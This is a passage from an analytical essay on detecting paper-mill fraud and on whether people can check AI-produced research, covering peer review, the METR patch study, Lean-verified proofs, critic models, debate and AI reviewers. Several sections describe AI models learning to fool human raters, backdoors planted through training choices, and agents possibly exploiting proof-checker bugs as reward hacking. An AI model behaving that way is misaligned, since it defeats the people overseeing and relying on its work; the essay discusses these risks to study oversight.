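These penalties are severe, but they came five and nine years after the two published papers appeared. Whether they deter anyone depends mostly on the chance of getting caught. If one buyer in 100 is punished, the penalty has to hurt 100 times as much as the paper helps before buying is not worth the risk, compared with four times as much if one in four is punished.

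Another Chinese measure could raise that chance. In September 2026 the science ministry described a campaign to investigate retracted papers and make such checks routine across government departments, according to National Business Daily. It also said that departments were acting against the websites and online shops that sell papers, and that a database of serious offenders would inform decisions on grants, awards and elections to the national academies. Journals retract perhaps a quarter of suspected mill papers, so consistently punishing authors when that happens would make buying a paper much riskier than it is now. The ministry did not say whether fewer people were buying papers.

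If punishment is linked to retraction, authors who could lose ten years of funding will fight a retraction harder, and their employer may help them. In the health commission's cases, the authors' own institutions imposed the penalties, so those institutions still had the conflict of interest that Richardson and colleagues described. Investigators also need to separate fraud from honest error, or authors will be afraid to report their own mistakes. Co-authors were punished too. Those on the 2021 paper received formal warnings, while several on the 2017 paper also lost a year's access to public research funds, though they may have known nothing about the purchase.

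### Changing what a paper is worth

Employers could instead make purchased papers less valuable. China is trying new ways to assess researchers at 123 universities and institutes, but the ministry gave no results. Richardson told Dominy that the contest between AI writers and AI detectors was "an unwinnable game" and that reformers should reduce the pressure to publish.

The Russian publication targets and the American business-school ranking both suggest that rewards drive what people submit, but neither shows that removing a target shrinks the market. If promotion panels stopped counting papers, they would have to judge candidates by reading their work, which takes time and expertise, or by reputation, which favours well-connected people.

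The potential gains are also much larger than the price of a paper. Dominy reports an estimate that the scheme behind the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, whose papers McIntosh traced into patents and guidelines, was worth the equivalent of more than $117 million. The scheme involved 312 scientists, who Dominy says obtained millions in new research funding. If most of the $117 million was grant money, it comes to about $375,000 per scientist, while the median price of a first-author place was $788. Some of the scientists would presumably have won grants anyway, but a buyer who expects even a small fraction of $375,000 will not be put off by a higher price.

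### People who investigate from outside

Volunteers and independent researchers have the best record of finding mill papers that journals had already accepted. Abalkina and colleagues matched adverts to conference papers, and IEEE retracted 1,417 papers at once. People outside the publishers also started most of the lists of suspect papers that researchers use to measure the problem.

Publicity can also disrupt sellers quickly. On 12 October 2026 Retraction Watch reported that a company called Springer, unrelated to the publisher, was offering authorship for sale. By 16 October the company's website was down. That is far quicker than a retraction, but a seller can open another website, just as the broker ARDA replaced its journals.

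Investigators take personal risks that publishers do not share. Some have faced legal threats, and even a complaint that never reaches court can take months and cost more than a volunteer can afford. Anonymity offers some protection if journals respect it. Retraction Watch described a case in which a journal revealed a postdoc's identity and authors responded with something "a bit like a threat".

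Publishers and funders could pay investigators for their time and legal defence, and give them access to editors' names and submission records. This would probably cost little compared with the $18 million in revenue Wiley lost in one quarter during the trouble at Hindawi. Nobody has tested how much more fraud such support would uncover. The support would need rules to protect the accused, since an investigator who publishes a mistaken list can damage many honest careers.

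### Rejecting papers or making fraud unprofitable

A mill's expected profit from one submission is the chance of acceptance times the income from a published paper, minus the cost of the attempt. Most item checks lower only the chance of acceptance. Demands for evidence can raise the cost of an attempt too, and changes in promotion rules can lower the income. With invented figures:

| Situation | Chance of acceptance | Income if published | Cost of attempt | Expected profit |
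|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 30% | $3,000 | $60 | $840 |
| Better checks on each paper | 10% | $3,000 | $60 | $240 |
| Better checks, and data required | 10% | $3,000 | $360 | −$60 |
| Better checks, and papers worth less to buyers | 10% | $500 | $60 | −$10 |

Better checks alone cut the profit by more than two-thirds, but the mill still makes money on every attempt. It must submit three times as many papers to publish the same number as before, and reviewers have to read every submission. The mill has a reason to stop only when an attempt costs more or a paper earns less.

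Limits and fees apply equally to honest authors and fabricators. A request for patient data is much easier for honest authors, who need to do little more than email data they already have, than for fabricators, who have to invent thousands of values that fit together. That difference and Carlisle's evidence that such requests expose false data are the main reasons to prefer this defence.

The advantage depends on fabricated data remaining hard to produce. Many of the spreadsheets that Carlisle caught contained copied rows and repeated sequences, because people had taken shortcuts to avoid the tedium of inventing patients one at a time. Software that generates a complete and varied set of patients would not need those shortcuts. If such a dataset cost a few dollars to make instead of $300, the third row of the table would look much like the second. Journals would then need records that are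 harder to invent, such as confirmation from the hospital that it treated the patients.

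## Can people still check what AI systems produce?

Asking for patient data worked at *Anaesthesia* because many fabricators left copied rows in their spreadsheets, which an editor could find without repeating the trial. People who check AI output also need mistakes to leave traces. AI researchers have debated for years how often they do, usually by asking whether work is easier to judge than to produce. The answer matters a great deal for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, many AI companies mainly plan to have AI systems do their safety research. People would then have to decide which results to trust.

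### Why judging work should be easier

Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) describes the plan at OpenAI, where Leike then worked, to have AI systems produce most of the alignment research so that people can spend their time evaluating it. Leike expects evaluation to take much less effort. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, a solution is easier to check than to find. Leike sees the same pattern in everyday life, where football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build.

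Peer review at the AI conference NeurIPS is the example closest to paper mills. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. In an experiment at the conference, reviewing committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, given that writing takes about 80 times as long as reviewing.

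The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because committees that reject most papers often agree by chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on about 62 per cent of them. If they each accepted a quarter and agreed on 77 per cent, the second committee would accept only 54 per cent of the papers the first accepted. Agreement was higher than chance would predict, so reviewers were evidently responding to something real in the papers. But agreement doesn't prove that either committee was right, since both can miss the same fabricated result.

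Leike gives several exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need expensive laboratory equipment to check the contents, and many supplements don't contain what their makers claim. Checking is also harder when the producer is trying to deceive the checker. For example, training an AI model involves many random choices, and somebody who controls them can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. A reviewer who doesn't know this trick could read the training code and find nothing wrong. Leike adds that if code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

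The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a stronger claim six months earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people could not verify alignment research proposed by AI systems. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because practical experience of research and development suggests that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offers little further support for the claim, and says he states most of the essay's disagreements without argument.

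Engineers usually improve a technology by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the failures that would force them to solve it may come too late. He still expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, including ones with small models deliberately designed to show alignment failures. But for some of the largest questions, people would have to rely more on careful reasoning than on tests.

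### Flaws the buyer never notices

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, traces most disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, from June 2024, Wentworth considers household objects such as a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any of them would reveal a flaw that makes life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for the flaw, so it doesn't affect sales, and the manufacturer has little reason to correct it. Wentworth thinks alignment research that people delegate to AI will usually have the same kind of flaw.

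Even if all this is true of household goods, delegation may still work. People gain a great deal by relying on things they could not have designed, and a refrigerator with an annoying flaw still keeps food cold. One commenter on Wentworth's post points out that a buyer with limited time only needs a product that improves their life, even if they could find ways to make it better after a long investigation.

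In a reply in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth denies having argued that most important properties are hard to verify. A single property is enough to block delegation if people need it to survive and cannot verify it. Suppose a safe AI system needs ten properties, and checkers can confirm nine of them almost perfectly but cannot judge the tenth. If half of the proposed systems lack the tenth, about half of those that pass every check will be unsafe, however thoroughly people check the other nine properties.

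In an earlier essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares the people in charge to the client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some of them in green ink. A client who doesn't understand the subject may ask for the wrong thing, choose the wrong expert and then fail to notice that the work is bad, in which case trial and error can't correct the failure.

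A critical reviewer replies beneath the essay that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so even a client with limited knowledge can gain something from an expert. The reviewer thinks this could work for AI if people move one step at a time, study each proposal closely and have strong protections against deception. Wentworth also treats expertise as a matter of degree. Clients usually catch more mistakes as they learn more, so Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn the subject themselves.

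Leike has another argument against deep pessimism. If nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so research by humans would be in trouble too. That is a good reason to think evaluation is possible, but it doesn't show that it is quick. Experts sometimes take years to settle a dispute, while a company that receives hundreds of AI-written results a week would need decisions much sooner. *Training AI to do alignment research* compares future AI research to the 2021 debate over whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about the speed of AI progress, which confused people because it involved reasonable points they couldn't judge.

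### Do mistakes leave signs?

Leike and Christiano disagree with Wentworth about whether the errors that matter leave signs that a less able or hurried checker can find. Leike and Christiano could still accept that some flaws escape buyers, and Wentworth could accept that a sudoku is easier to check than to solve.

In one example from the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post, a contractor delivers a large piece of code for an app. The customer wants it to do what they asked and to have no security holes. Using the app may reveal a missing feature, but the app could work perfectly for years with a security hole that no ordinary user would trigger. A program can check code against a formal specification, but writing an exact specification may take as much work as writing the code.

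In the second case, someone reads a biology paper claiming that a protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. The reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but cannot reliably tell from one paper whether the result is right. Reviewers of mill papers had the same problem.

Leike's comparison of hours also leaves out that a reviewer has to deal with methods someone else chose, while people who write their own code can stick to methods they understand. But a reviewer can refuse to approve anything confusing. As another commenter on Wentworth's post notes, a good code reviewer asks for an explanation or a simpler version, so the most dangerous errors are those the reviewer feels sure are not there.

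That rule protects users only if reviewers have time to enforce it. Suppose a team can review 50 changes a week and sends back 20 for clarification. If all 20 return the next week, the team has room for only 30 new changes. A manager who wants to clear the queue will be tempted to approve unclear work. Even plain errors can get through a rushed or careless review. When the *BMJ* planted major errors in papers, its reviewers missed most of them.

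### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to test the dispute because developers can run code and see what happens. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares automated tests with the judgment of people who know the software well. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed code change), which counts as a solution if it passes the project's automated tests.

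METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although all of them had once been good enough to merge into the project's main code. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

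Some rejected patches were only wordy or ignored the project's style. Others damaged other parts of the software or failed to solve the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. This supports Leike's side when the checker is an expert who knows the project and has time to look. It also supports Wentworth's warning about clients, because a customer who relied on the tests would have accepted about twice as many patches as the experts did.

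The experiment does not show how many faults the maintainers missed, because METR did not plant known errors or track the patches in use. METR's adjustment accounts for good patches that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad patches that they wrongly accept. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, METR divides by 68 per cent and reports a score of 50 per cent. But if they wrongly accept one in ten of the bad patches, only about 41 per cent of the patches are good enough.

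The gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single maintainer in the study, so one person's strictness could explain much of the difference. METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, that length was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are imprecise because the benchmark has few long tasks.

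Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and current models are much more capable. The models in the study also had only one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study is poor evidence of how good AI-written code is now, but it still gives reason not to treat a passed test as proof that code is ready to use.

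A US export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and many developers went back to the older, weaker Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a November paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the change barely affected how much of their work was merged. Limits on how much code people could review might explain this, but so might the older model already being good enough for most of the work.

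The most direct test of Leike's claim would compare how long it takes to check a patch with how long it takes to write one. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would need to write a proper patch from scratch, but its report gives no results for either. If a typical review took five minutes and writing a patch took an hour, people could check far more code than they could write, but if a review took 40 minutes, AI would save them much less time than its output suggests.

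### How much time do scientists spend checking?

Scientists report that AI saves them a lot of time, and they spend some of it checking AI output. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Achim reports that, in the same survey, 46 per cent of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours.

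For the other 54 per cent, checking uses up no more than a quarter of the time AI saves. This seems to favour Leike, because most of these scientists seem to check AI output in much less time than it saves them. But the survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers who ran it work for Google or Google DeepMind. More importantly, time spent checking doesn't show how many mistakes the checks found. A scientist who checks an analysis for one minute and misses a serious error will report a larger saving than one who finds it after an hour.

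*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper about measuring the time AI saves, describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked an AI drafter's work. When the reviewer was told the drafter was more reliable than it was, it finished faster but let wrong figures through to the client. The experiment didn't involve human reviewers, who may behave differently, but they too have reason to check less when they trust the source.

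The paper recommends reporting a break-even defect cost, which is the amount of harm a missed error must do to cancel out the time saved by lighter checking. Suppose lighter checking saves 20 minutes per report and lets one extra error through in every ten reports. That saves 200 minutes for each extra error, so lighter checking is worthwhile only if the error does less than 200 minutes' worth of harm. That might be true of a spelling mistake in an internal memo but not of a wrong dose in a medical guideline.

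Scientists' ChatGPT messages give a different view from their own estimates. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. For the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

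This looks like a sensible use of limited time, but the study cannot show whether the scientists questioned the right outputs. They may have followed up on difficult requests because the first answers were visibly worse. A confident, well-written error might prompt no follow-up at all. The figure also leaves out checks that scientists make elsewhere, such as running the code or reading a cited paper, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the answers went unchecked.

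Office workers seem to lose a larger share of the time AI saves them. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which AI users saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning requests. If the 11 hours don't account for this work, users keep less than half of the time saved. The six-hour figure isn't directly comparable with the scientists' because it includes repairs as well as checks.

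Codreanu and colleagues also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A model can suggest 50 explanations for a result in an afternoon, but a laboratory may need weeks to test each one. Close reading can rule out the implausible ones, but often only an experiment can show which of the rest is true. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) therefore calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

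Science can have this backlog without becoming less productive. A laboratory with 50 plausible hypotheses can begin with the best one, which may be better than anything it would have tested before. The danger is that people start to treat untested ideas as findings because there are too many to check. Scientists in the survey reported a shift towards safer questions, which could also do harm if it keeps them from trying more original work.

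### Can people check AI-run alignment research?

Researchers can eventually test a hypothesis about a protein in a laboratory, but no experiment would settle some questions about future AI systems in time. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith argues for starting with research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He hopes the results can then help automate conceptual research, which relies more on argument.

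Suppose an AI system proposes a method for finding backdoors in other models. Researchers can test it by planting backdoors in 100 models, leaving another 100 alone and counting how often the method is right, even if they couldn't have invented it themselves. If the AI instead argues that a much more capable system would never try to deceive people, researchers can't safely test this claim by building that system.

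Wentworth's objection applies even to the backdoor test. People have no systems far more intelligent than themselves to experiment on, so they must decide whether a result from weaker models will hold for stronger ones. The method might find every backdoor that human researchers plant but miss one that a more capable AI designs. A good score would be useful evidence, but someone would still need to understand enough to judge what the test left out.

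Even a failure in use may not show which piece of work was faulty. In another example from the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product. The product fails, and nobody can tell which part was responsible without a long investigation. An AI safety plan could similarly depend on many separate pieces of research.

Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* offers some comfort by pointing out that other fields have similar problems. Companies also need to evaluate AI-run research in science, engineering and AI capabilities. If checking holds back valuable work, they will have a strong reason to develop better methods, which alignment researchers could also use. But mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and better methods might arrive only after AI systems have become dangerous.

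People can also learn something from how a model reached its answer, as a teacher does from a student's working. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this is becoming harder, because frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

### When human approval trains the model

Developers use people's judgments to train AI systems as well as to check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Leike reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, needed only about 50,000 comparisons. People rated its answers as highly as one would expect from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size.

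That was strong evidence that human approval could make models more useful. But a rating error does more harm in training than in an ordinary check. A rater who prefers a convincing false answer helps teach the model to give more like it, whereas an editor who accepts a false paper publishes only that paper. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

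Training can make a model's mistakes harder to notice even if the model has no intention to deceive. Suppose it answers 100 difficult questions and gets 60 right. Of the 40 wrong answers, 20 contain a mistake that raters notice and 20 look correct. Training then removes the visible mistakes, but only five of those 20 answers become right. The other 15 are still wrong, but in ways that raters miss.

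| Per 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong, and raters notice | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong, but raters approve | 20 | 35 |
| Total approved | 80 | 100 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 25% | 35% |

The model has improved slightly, and the raters now approve everything it writes. But someone who relies on their approval is more likely than before to accept a wrong answer. A developer who looked only at approval would conclude that training had worked very well.

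Leike expected this problem and wrote that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators", but still considered the method very valuable. The two views are consistent because an imperfect signal can improve a model for a long time before the errors it misses become the main concern, though it is hard to notice when that happens.

Alignment research may face this difficulty from the start. Wentworth argues that non-expert raters cannot reliably reward expert reasoning because they cannot tell it from a good imitation. *Training AI to do alignment research* describes a related worry that a model trained by people who don't know how to solve a problem will repeat their mistaken ideas.

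As a precaution, a developer can mix in questions whose answers it knows but the raters don't, then track how often raters approve a wrong answer as training goes on. In the example above, the share of wrong answers that raters approved would rise from half to all, even as accuracy improved. This works for arithmetic or for programs with known faults. It is much harder for open questions in alignment research, because the developer doesn't know the answers either.

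## Can automated checkers close the gap?

In mathematics, a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody has solved the problem before. The proof has to be formal, which means it spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

Mathematicians most often write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with a shared library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. This check requires no understanding of the argument and does not depend on the author's honesty.

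Formal proofs used to take too much work to write for routine use in checking. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI systems can now do most of the writing. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

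On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the release contained about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper for people to read. At five seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to read it.

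The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Dozens of people had run the code through Lean without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had then accepted the proof.

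They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that discoveries of flaws in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a flaw instead of proving the theorem, a form of reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to.

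Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. To pass, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every checker that people ran on it. Breitner's own checker, which the community used on the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

### What people still have to read

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what everyone thinks it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might state this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

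Lean would expose this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both above 2 and below 2, no number would qualify, and the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a proof of it, even though the proof would have no bearing on Fermat's problem.

For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

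The classification of finite simple groups was harder to check in this way. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal version of 43.1 million lines, which its staff had produced in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. Mathlib did not yet define many of the groups, so the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Checking those definitions means reading only one line for every 7,700 in the proof. But when Buzzard wrote about it in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

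Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formalization also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for it and used a different one. The classification itself turned out to be right, but checking every step found errors in literature that mathematicians had relied on for decades.

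The label "checked in Lean" can also mislead readers when the code covers only part of a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a more limited result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean confirmed the paper's main result, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

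Even when the code proves the right theorem, the written argument may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, but anyone reading the original proof would still learn the wrong factorisation.

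Bastounis and colleagues found a less obvious mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper is stronger than the closest result in the Lean code. The code therefore does not verify that estimate, though the researchers do not say the paper is wrong. The mismatch matters mostly to mathematicians who want to reuse the intermediate steps.

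Most research cannot be checked this way. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a table of tumour sizes, but not that anyone measured the tumours. An automated checker therefore has to make a judgment about most papers and AI outputs.

### Critics and debates

A critic model looks for faults in another model's output and describes them to a person. This can save a lot of time, because a specific claim is easier to check than a whole program. If the critic flags a crash on line 40 when a list is empty, a programmer can test that in a minute.

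*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested a critic that OpenAI had trained to review code from ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The critic found more bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Today's models are much stronger, but someone still has to check which of the reported bugs are real.

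In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks a winner. Researchers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to attack. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. Language model judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

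The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Judges of a suspect research paper would not have such a reliable text, since its data might be invented. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped most when the debaters had read something the judge had not. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate therefore looks most useful when the evidence is real but the judge lacks the time or access to read it.

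### AI reviewers at three conferences

For its 2026 meeting, the large AI conference AAAI gave every paper that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It assessed each paper in five stages, including one for the experiments and one for correctness, and could run code to test calculations. It then drafted, criticised and revised its review. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. It gave no scores, and at least two people also reviewed every paper.

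Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to exaggerate minor problems. About 47 per cent of the reviewers and senior organisers who responded agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and about 49 per cent that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

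These answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things, which is a good reason to use both. But people chose whether to respond, and a review can seem thorough without being right. Only 14 per cent of the reviewers and organisers said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

AI can also comment on human reviews. In a randomised trial at the ICLR 2025 conference, some reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of them revised their reviews. The feedback led to longer reviews, and judges who did not know about the feedback found these more informative. This is good evidence that the reviews became clearer, but it does not show that the reviewers found more errors.

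Many reviewers use AI without any such system. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR, a major AI conference. The estimate came from Pangram, the company whose detector *Organization Science* used. According to a study that Kim and colleagues cite, such detectors often class a review as AI-written when a person wrote it and only polished the text with a model. The share of reviewers who handed over their judgment to AI could therefore be lower.

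Banning AI from peer review may not change scores or acceptance rates much. ICML, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 papers in 2026, randomly assigned some reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the work. The conference accepted about 27 per cent of papers under each policy, and the average scores were almost identical.

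The trial compared policies rather than actual AI use, though, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Pangram classed only 52 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37 per cent under the looser policy. Either many reviewers did not admit to using AI or Pangram wrongly flagged many human-written reviews. In both cases, the similar acceptance rates are weak evidence of how AI assistance affects a reviewer's judgment.

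### How many serious errors do AI reviewers find?

Surveys cannot show how many errors a reviewer missed, so researchers also test AI reviewers on papers with known errors. SPOT, a benchmark that Ma cites as evidence of weak automated checking, uses 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. When Son, Hong and colleagues released it in 2025, the best model found 21 per cent of the errors. Only about 6 per cent of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a person would have had to read about 16 reported problems to find each match. Some of the others may also have been real errors, because nobody had a complete list of the papers' errors.

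Biswas and colleagues later used a language model to insert 783 faults into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. A single request for a review found 43 per cent of them. The full AAAI system found 64 per cent:

| Type of planted fault | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
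| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Breaking the review into stages raised the detection rate by about half. For significance, the specialised stage found 53 per cent of the faults, but the final review omitted some of its findings. A system that has to write one readable report can leave out a problem it has already found, as a human editor can.

The faults in SPOT came from real papers, while a language model created the ones in the AAAI test and another model decided whether each review had found them. The results therefore don't show that AI reviewers became three times as good after SPOT. AI reviewers may be better at finding faults that an AI invented than faults that human authors overlooked. The AAAI test also measured only missed faults, so an editor cannot use it to estimate how many false complaints to expect.

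Human reviewers set a low standard. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. An AI reviewer that misses a third of serious faults could still be a large improvement, especially if it misses different ones than human reviewers do.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose 1,000 AI outputs each contain a serious fault, and two checkers each miss 20 per cent of the faults. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, the second misses 20 per cent of the 200 faults that got past the first, so 40 faults, or 4 per cent, get past both. If both checkers miss the same faults, the second adds nothing and 200 get through.

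Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. If both checkers are unable to detect the same 100 faults, and each misses a random 100 of the other 900, then about 111 faults get past both. A third checker of the same kind would only reduce this to about 101, because it would also miss the 100 faults that the first two can't detect.

Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

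This is a problem for anyone who plans to have one company's model check another's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it. A high score from a similar model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from an independent checker. All three studies tested older models, so the exact figures may have changed.

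Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they all read the same AI review. *Fighting Fire with Fire* models each reviewer's verdict as a weighted average of their own judgment and the AI's. When an editor averages the verdicts, the reviewers' own errors tend to cancel out, but the AI's error remains because it is in every verdict.

In the table's example, the AI is as accurate as one person, and every reviewer gives the AI's review half the weight. The table shows the average squared error of the panel's verdict, so lower numbers are better.

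| Reviewers on the panel | Each working alone | All reading the same AI review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

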